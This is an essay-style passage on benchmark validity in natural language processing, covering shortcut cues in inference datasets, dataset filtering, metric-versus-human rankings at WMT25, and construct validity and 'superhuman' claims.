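| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

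Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone does not help predict the label. A system that sees both sentences can score 100% by learning which label goes with each of the nine combinations of code words, without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% on the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. The extra 4.5 points equal 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model missed. For example, adding the word "camera" was enough for BERT to label the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, presumably because children near cameras in these captions are usually smiling.

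Some of the gain may be legitimate. In another example, the extra noun was "train" and the hypothesis was about a boy playing with toys, so a toy train is at least relevant. Still, a hypothesis-only baseline would have missed the pattern with "camera".

### Counting cues

A baseline's score doesn't identify the cues behind it. Cue statistics do, and the productivity and coverage measures from the argument task are one version. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

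PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

PMI favours rare words with extreme patterns, so researchers have to smooth the counts or set a minimum frequency. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test that takes frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI. Suppose one word occurs 20 times, 60% of them in contradictions, and another occurs 20,000 times, 38% of them in contradictions. PMI ranks the first word higher, but its z is 2.5 and the second word's is 14. Testing all of SNLI's roughly 28,000 different words raises the threshold for z to about 5, so only the second word counts as a reliable cue.

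This test finds far more cues in SNLI than PMI does, including ordinary words such as "to" and "for" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). Such a statistic can establish that a word correlates with a label, but not whether the correlation is illegitimate. Gardner and colleagues define every such correlation as spurious, arguing that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. They include even "amazing" in film reviews, because a competent reader knows that the word can be negated or sarcastic. They accept, however, that a program meant only to sort reviews would do well to use it.

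### New test items

An adversarial test set shows whether a system depends on a cue, provided little else changes. A lower score could also mean that the new items are harder or their labels less reliable. Testing people on the same items helps separate these explanations. If the score doesn't drop, this rules out dependence only on the cues that no longer predict the right answer in the new set.

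HANS, a well-known adversarial set for natural language inference (NLI), tests whether models rely on word overlap. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of such tests, cites counts for MultiNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The correct label was entailment for 2,158 of these pairs and something else for 261. HANS includes pairs with the same full overlap but no entailment, of the kind "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

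An adversarial set can introduce new proxies. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if organisers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would signal that the label is *not* contradiction. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses meant to fool a model. Given only the hypothesis, RoBERTa still scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds of data, where chance is about a third. With the premise, it scored 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0%. The paper attributes the tiny gains in the last two rounds to very difficult test items, because the same training data gave about 86% on MultiNLI. Even so, a score of 43% on those rounds is hardly evidence that a system uses the premise.

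Collecting new data by the old procedure has a different weakness, which Gardner and colleagues describe with a simple model. Imagine that a writer discards a share r of the negative reviews containing "amazing" and keeps all the positive ones. If the two kinds were equally common before, the share of positive reviews among those that remain is

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, this share is about 56%, no matter how many reviews the writer produces. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect and learn.

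The same cues can persist even when the writer changes. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI. The classifiers scored 64% and 72% on SNLI itself, but 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. A good score on such data would therefore not rule out a shortcut.

A more informative procedure is to test hypothesis-only models on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports such results using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. A model trained on SNLI scored 0.625 on SICK but about 0.5 on JOCI. Cues from MultiNLI were misleading on JOCI.

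Deliberately handicapped entries, such as the sentinel metrics in machine translation, test the ranking method rather than the data or a particular system. If such an entry ranks low, that suggests only that the method rewards the ability the entry lacks.

### The dispute over balancing

Once organisers have found proxies, they can try to remove them, either by deleting predictable items or by adding items that balance the cues. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) argue for deletion in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. Their program, AFLite, doesn't require anyone to guess the cues in advance. It represents each item by a vector from RoBERTa, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and records how often they correctly predict the label of an item they haven't seen. It then deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process.

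The filtering algorithm AFLite cut SNLI from 550,000 items to 182,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human performance stayed high. The filtering itself caused part of this fall, because AFLite deleted the items that were easiest to predict from RoBERTa's vectors.

The results on other datasets are better evidence. On three types of HANS item where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, training on the filtered data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random SNLI sample of the same size lowered accuracy on all three. But entailment was never the right answer on these items, so a model that simply answered "entailment" less often would also improve. Filtering slightly lowered scores on some other tests.

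Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that this approach can succeed completely. Their first argument is that balancing single words isn't enough. Take four training examples:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no word is a cue. But a model that memorises the four pairs of words will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the designers would also have to balance pairs of words. In this dataset, each phrase would then have both labels equally often, leaving nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove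 the spurious cues and keep the useful ones.

They also doubt such a point would be desirable. People rely on default assumptions when they lack context, for instance that someone who gets a present is happy or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model that had never learned them would understand less. Gururangan and colleagues had a similar worry about deleting easy items, since "animal" does follow from "dog".

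Models have also soon caught up with filtered tests. The first systems scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSwag, two filtered tests of how well a system can continue a text. Within a year or two, the best scores were 86% and 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering removes some cues and can help models generalise, but they would rather give models more examples of negation and sarcasm, let them decline to answer, and train them on far fewer labelled examples.

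The argument against balancing is stronger for training data than for test data. Organisers can balance the test set and leave the training set alone, so models can still learn useful defaults. They also don't have to balance every combination, and can instead give each hypothesis three premises, one for each label, much as the revised argument task and the balanced image questions used pairs. Models can then still use the relation between the two sentences, but spurious patterns that span both sentences, like Feng's code words, remain.

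### Automated discovery with causal checks

Most of these tests either require someone to suspect a cue first or don't show whether a model uses the cues they find. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) presents a program that searches for cues and then checks whether a particular model depends on them.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false. A program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier under test gives that label too often to examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Finally, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.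 In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label.

On MultiNLI, 625 proposals were reduced to ten cues. The program rediscovered word overlap, negation and sentence length without being told what to look for. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Removing one form of word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

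The cue most strongly associated with its label, contradiction, was a word like "always" or "every" in the premise together with one like "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction were about ten times as high with the cue as without it (odds ratio 10.01). The final check did not show that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it.

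That is sound in general, but this cue is a weak example. The probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two cues that the program did confirm for BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the check may have had too few examples to reach significance. The cue also may not be spurious, because "always" and "never" often contradict each other.

On film reviews, the program tested 13 strongly correlated cues, all words of praise or criticism, and found that BERT depended on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words are what the task measures. But an edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to leave or add other signs of a negative opinion. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT would handle sarcasm, which concerned Gardner and colleagues.

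Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to retrain BERT to rely on them less. This raised its score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its score on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. The program can find only cues that fit into a line of code, not differences in topic or style. Its edits also remove overlapping cues together, so the measured effect of each cue may be too large.

### What organisers can require before ranking

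Schlegel and colleagues found no information about spurious correlations for 36 of the 75 datasets they examined. They recommend that anyone who presents a new dataset also publish partial-input baselines, which need few resources to run. Shared-task organisers can follow this advice by running a blind baseline for each part of the input and listing the scores beside the entries in the official results. The baselines should use a model about as strong as the competitors', since stronger models find more cues.

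Organisers can also ask each team for an ablation, a second score for its system with part of the input missing. Elazar and colleagues explain that deleting the premise at test time is unreliable, because a system trained on sentence pairs may fail on a single sentence just because it has never seen one. Instead, teams can retrain the system without the premise, or organisers can mix pairs with swapped premises into the hidden test set. The second option requires only the system's answers, so it works even if a team keeps its code private.

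The checklist for shared tasks by Parra Escartín and colleagues covers much of the necessary disclosure. It suggests that organisers tell teams in advance whether they must submit a system paper to be ranked, and whether they must release their code and list all the data they used. In their survey, 83% of respondents favoured exact reporting of additional data. The checklist has no item for blind baselines or ablations. It also suggests that organisers might publish only the top scores, to spare weaker teams embarrassment. That could hide entries that attempted the intended reasoning but scored below systems that used a shortcut.

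The checklist also covers whether the annotation guidelines are public and the data collection is documented. The documentation should include the sample answers given to workers, because a reader who knew SNLI's example about animals outdoors could have predicted some of the cues. Gururangan and colleagues suggest varying the instructions and running a baseline during collection to flag sentences that follow an overused pattern, while workers can still write different ones.

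## What a benchmark ranking can support

When people say that system A beat system B on a benchmark, they may mean any of three things:

- A agrees with these labels more than B does.
- A is better at the task than B.
- A has the ability the task is named after.

Anyone who has the labels can check the first claim by counting. The other two need premises that the scores can't provide. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare such premises to the spans of a bridge between score and conclusion, because a single failed premise can bring down the conclusion even if the others hold.

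| Claim | What it needs besides the scores |
|---|---|
| A agrees with the labels more, on new items too | A lead larger than sampling error |
| A is better at the task | Labels that track the intended quantity, and a lead that would survive a change in incidental correlations |
| A has the ability | Evidence that the ability produces the score, and a score that is high enough in absolute terms |

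### A lead larger than sampling error

Suppose system A gets 750 of 1,000 items right and system B gets 730. Only the items that exactly one system gets right affect the comparison. If A alone is right on 120 items and B alone on 100, the lead of 20 could easily be luck, because the standard error of the difference is about √(120 + 100), or 15. If A alone is right on 25 and B alone on 5, the standard error is about √30, or 5.5, and the same lead is very unlikely to be luck.

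With a small test set, such as the 37 English words in the 2020 task on meaning change, even a large lead can be due to luck. When a ranking averages scores over several datasets, one unusual dataset can decide the winner. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims to the top rank, examined ten benchmarks in six fields. Rankings were fairly stable on the language-model benchmarks MMLU and LiveBench, but more fragile for tabular data, where different methods do best on different kinds of dataset.

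### The same translation systems, ranked twice

The general translation task at WMT25 is a good test of whether labels track the intended quantity, because the organisers ranked the same translations by automatic metrics and then by human scores. Thirty-six teams took part, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. Annotators could not score that many, so the organisers used the metrics to choose which systems, usually 18 per language pair, went on to human evaluation.

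*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) published the automatic results first. For most languages, it put five scores on a common scale and averaged them. Two came from GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a language model to judge a translation, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for one score and Command A for the other. The other three came from the trained metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi.

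They warned that this ranking might be biased towards systems that use re-ranking, and that the human ranking would replace it. A system with re-ranking generates many candidate translations of a text and then chooses one. There are two common ways to choose:

- Quality estimation: a metric compares each candidate with the source, and the system outputs the one with the highest score.
- Minimum Bayes risk decoding: the system treats its own candidates as stand-ins for a human reference, and outputs the one that is most similar to the rest on average.

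In the second method, a candidate h gets the score

score(h) = (1/n) × Σ u(h, r)

where u is a metric that compares two translations and the sum covers the n candidates r. "Risk" means expected loss, and a translation close to most of the plausible alternatives is a fairly safe choice.

Both methods can improve translations, but they also favour candidates that the metric overrates. Suppose annotators would give two candidates 80 and 78, while the metric gives them 82 and 88. Choosing the second raises the metric's score by 6 points but lowers quality by 2. If quality and the metric's errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width across the candidates, then on average half of the gain in the metric's score is real. The rest is error, which still counts in the system's favour if the organisers use the same metric or a similar one.

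Training a model with a metric as the reward carries the same risk. Kocmi and colleagues combined several metrics to limit the problem but acknowledged that the scores of trained metrics are often highly correlated. Some teams had also used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward.

### What changed under human scoring

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the official results. In most language pairs, annotators marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. For Korean they used MQM, a system of error penalties.

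The table shows systems' places in the automatic ranking, then in the human ranking, for translation from English. Both rankings include only the 18 systems that annotators scored in each language, not the human translations they also scored. The last row shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| System | Egyptian Arabic | Japanese | Russian | Korean | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
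| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 → 13 | 1 → 7 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 4 |
| Wenyiil | 2 → 17 | 5 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 5 → 8 | – |
| CommandA-WMT | 5 → 8 | 8 → 6 | 2 → 8 | 3 → 7 | 11 → 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 → 3 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 → 1 | 4 → 5 | 9 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Claude 4 | 13 → 5 | 12 → 9 | 12 → 5 | 8 → 4 | 7 → 7 |
| All 18 systems | −0.29 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A difference of one place in the ranking often means little, so the organisers gave each system a range of ranks, which extends until a statistical test finds a significant difference. With the human translation included in the ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT's range was 8–12 in Japanese, 11–16 in Egyptian Arabic and 1–3 in Korean.

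Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first under automatic scoring in 15 of the 16 language pairs that annotators later scored. Under human scoring, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of the 16. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two rankings may come from Shy-hunyuan-MT's training, which used a larger version of XCOMET and a GEMBA judge as rewards.

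That is plausible, but the system was also good. It did best in 10 language pairs among openly licensed systems of up to 20 billion parameters, and in Korean, human evaluators gave it the highest score of any system. Its training may have both improved its translations and inflated its automatic scores.

The evidence on re-ranking is mixed. Wenyiil and Algharb both used quality estimation and minimum Bayes risk decoding, yet Wenyiil rose under human scoring in Japanese and Russian, and Algharb went from fourth to first in Chinese. The organisers' warning was reasonable, but these results don't show that re-ranking generally places a system too high in the automatic ranking. A cleaner test would have annotators score the same model's translations with and without re-ranking.

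### The wrong kind of Arabic

The reversal in Egyptian Arabic probably has a simpler cause. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and annotators scored nine of the 18 systems below 4 out of 100. The organisers note that quality estimation metrics would probably not detect this error, because their input usually doesn't include the name of the target language.

The separate metric scores fit this explanation. CometKiwi, which isn't given the target language, ranked the 18 systems in nearly the reverse of the human order (a correlation of about −0.83). GEMBA-ESA's prompt names the language, and its correlation with the human order was about 0.73 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. But naming the language was not enough. With Command A as the judge, Algharb got the highest score, 80.0, while annotators gave it 3.2.

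A translation could be good Arabic and still get a low human score on this task. The automatic ranking might have been much more accurate if the task had been to translate into Modern Standard Arabic. Which system is better depends on the task description, and most of the metrics measured performance on a slightly different task.

Human labels can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. When several annotators scored the same passages, their scores had an average correlation of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. In Serbian, which has two alphabets, annotators marked every word of some passages as an error because the text was in Latin letters. They gave such passages anything from 10 to 90 points.

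A researcher therefore re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents for eight systems and the human translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT stayed near the top. Claude 4 scored notably lower than before, about the same as UvA-MT, which the script problem may have pushed down. The check supports the broad division between strong and weak systems better than particular ranks in the middle.

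### When a shortcut changes the order

A benchmark score can be too high for every system while their order is still right. Let T be the score a system would get if the proxies no longer predicted the labels, and g what it gains from them. Then A's lead over B is

(T_A − T_B) + (g_A − g_B)

If system A's score without the proxy (T) is 70 and system B's is 66, and both gain 10 points from the proxy, they score 80 and 76. Both scores are inflated, but A still leads by 4. If A instead gains 4 points and B gains 12, they score 74 and 78, and B leads. The order reverses whenever the weaker system's extra gain is larger than the stronger system's real lead.

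Gains from a shortcut tend to be similar when teams train similar systems on the same data. In the first visual question answering challenge, every system lost points on the balanced test set, but their order stayed the same. Gains differ when only some systems have learned the cue. In the argument task, GIST's lead of more than ten points disappeared on the revised items. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT had been trained on versions of the metrics used to rank it, which most of its rivals probably had not.

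ImageNet is the best-known case in which models' scores fell but, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, their rankings remained intact. Models did about 11–14% worse when researchers rebuilt the test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that in one version of the new data, the 13 best models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and none moved by more than one place.

*Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the mix of test items in SQuAD and MNLI affected the ranking less than the scores. *SHELF* (2026) compared rankings of models that classify books by subject. In an early comparison, the ranking on its artificial catalogue records had rank correlations of 0.877 and 0.777 with the rankings on two natural collections. The rank correlation between the two natural collections was higher, at 0.958.

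Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives much firmer support to claims about which models are better than to claims about how often they will be right. Even if a ranking holds, the size of a model's lead may not, since the differences between models shrank when experts allowed several labels per image. About 20% of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label, and the official metric accounted for this crudely by allowing each model five guesses per image. A model could list "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and get full marks.

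Ranking systems in the same order on an old and a new dataset provides limited evidence that they have learned the task. Both datasets can contain the same shortcut, and a system that relies on it can come first on both.

### The causal account of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from test results.

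Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity strictly in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A correlation between the two is not enough. In the theatre example, the number of seats affects the multiplying system's answer but only correlates with the answer of the system that looks at the chandelier.

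On this account, a Story Cloze score is a valid measure of story comprehension only if differences in comprehension produce the differences in score. The endings-only classifier never saw the stories, so comprehension can't have produced its score. The account also makes it doubtful that a benchmark can measure "reasoning" if reasoning isn't a single attribute.

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how an attribute affects scores, rather than how it correlates with other attributes. For language tasks, that means experiments like the one with edited premises in natural language inference. A practical difficulty is that most scores have several causes. XCOMET's scores probably reflect both translation quality and the difficulty of the source, and the definition alone doesn't settle how much influence from source difficulty is acceptable.

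Researchers still disagree about whether validity should have this narrow meaning. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues also defend a causal concept in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, whereas current guidelines tie validity to whether an interpretation of the scores is acceptable. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two approaches complementary because, in their view, the causal account explains what validity is and the other explains how to justify a particular conclusion.

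### The predictive view

Someone who only wants to choose a system may not care how it gets its score. On the predictive view, a score is good enough if it predicts how well the system will perform in use, even if the mechanism behind the score has little to do with the ability the task is named after.

Paullada and colleagues, again following Schlangen, make a related distinction between two reasons for interest in a task. Some tasks correspond directly to a use, such as transcribing speech. Their benchmarks have to match that use closely, with test data like the data the system will process. Other tasks stand for a general capability, and researchers have to show that success on them depends on abilities that carry over to other tasks.

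The predictive view is strongest when the test data and the data in use share the same incidental correlations. A company that translates IT manuals might do well with a quality estimator that depends partly on quotation marks, as long as its future manuals resemble the old ones. Some proxies also affect the outcome themselves, as when difficult source texts cause bad translations.

One objection to the predictive view is that these correlations can change, sometimes because people rely on the score. Metrics that agree well with human scores on ordinary translations may agree less well once teams start training systems to maximize them. A defender can reply that such a metric has then failed as a forecast too, and that forecasts should be checked on the newest systems. That is fair, but it gives up one attraction of the view, which is that a forecast that worked once can be used without understanding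 why it worked.

### Evidence that would decide between them

One way to test whether the mechanism matters in practice is to find systems with similar benchmark scores that depend on a shortcut to different degrees. Researchers can measure this dependence as the drop on an adversarial test set. They would then follow the systems in actual use and fit

performance in use = a + b × benchmark score + c × dependence on the shortcut

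If c is close to zero, even after the texts or users change, knowing about the shortcut doesn't improve the forecast, and the predictive view is enough for that use. If c is clearly negative, anyone who wants a good forecast has to study the mechanism too. The answer could differ from one use to another.

If a company had chosen the top system in WMT25's automatic ranking for Korean, it would have got the system with the best human score. If it had done the same for Egyptian Arabic, it would have got translations that annotators scored at 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, in tenth place, got 77.0. The predictive view can easily explain why this rule was bad for Arabic, but the company would have needed human scores, or some knowledge of what the metrics don't measure, to find out before choosing.

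A good forecast of a system's accuracy is enough to support the claim "This model will answer 80% of next year's questions correctly," but not the claim "This model reads chest X-rays." The second claim is about how the model produces its answers. Correct answers alone don't establish it, since a text-only model that reliably predicts most of them can't read X-rays.

A high rank doesn't show that a system can do the task, because one system will rank first even if they all do poorly. For translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed eighth in the automatic ranking and first in the human one. But its average score was 9.8 out of 100, and the organisers called the translations largely unusable.

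### "Superhuman" language understanding

Claims about ability were especially bold when systems began to outscore people on tests of language understanding. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined eight popular benchmarks with human scores. The best systems beat the human score on six. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, people ranked eighth.

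The comparison between people and systems on SuperGLUE was often unequal, because on most tasks people had answered only a small sample of the questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. The standard error of that score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 83% to 95%. The best system in the comparison scored 92.4%, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

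Some of the labels were also wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the gold answer is "true". A careful reader is marked wrong, while a system may match the label by picking up patterns in the data. Low pay may also have reduced the human scores, since workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour.

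A high average score can hide a very low score on a particular test. VEGA v2 was one of the five best systems on SuperGLUE, but it scored −0.4 on a diagnostic set of inference questions, where 0 is chance level. People scored 76.6, and the other four systems scored between 67.8 and 72.9. A result so far below those of similar systems might come from a technical fault, but the low score could not be seen from the overall ranking.

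Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't show that the systems had superhuman ability or that people were still better, since either claim would have required a fair comparison. The systems they examined are now several generations old, so their analysis is useful as a critique of how researchers made the comparison, but not as evidence about what current models can do.

### Construct validity in newer benchmarks

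In a later review, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found many of the same weaknesses. They had 29 experts examine 445 articles, published between 2018 and 2024, that presented language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most didn't even check whether sampling error could explain the differences.

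Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Of all the articles, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers used a generous standard for evidence, accepting cases where the designers only suggested that their test came closer to what users want.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing unrelated skills separately. If a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, a model that solves the problem may still lose points for formatting. They also warn about drawing questions from convenient sources, as 27.0% of the benchmarks in their review did for at least part of their data. The mathematics exam AIME, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score may not predict how a model handles larger ones.

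Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Without such a comparison, even someone who takes the predictive view has little basis for trusting the ranking.
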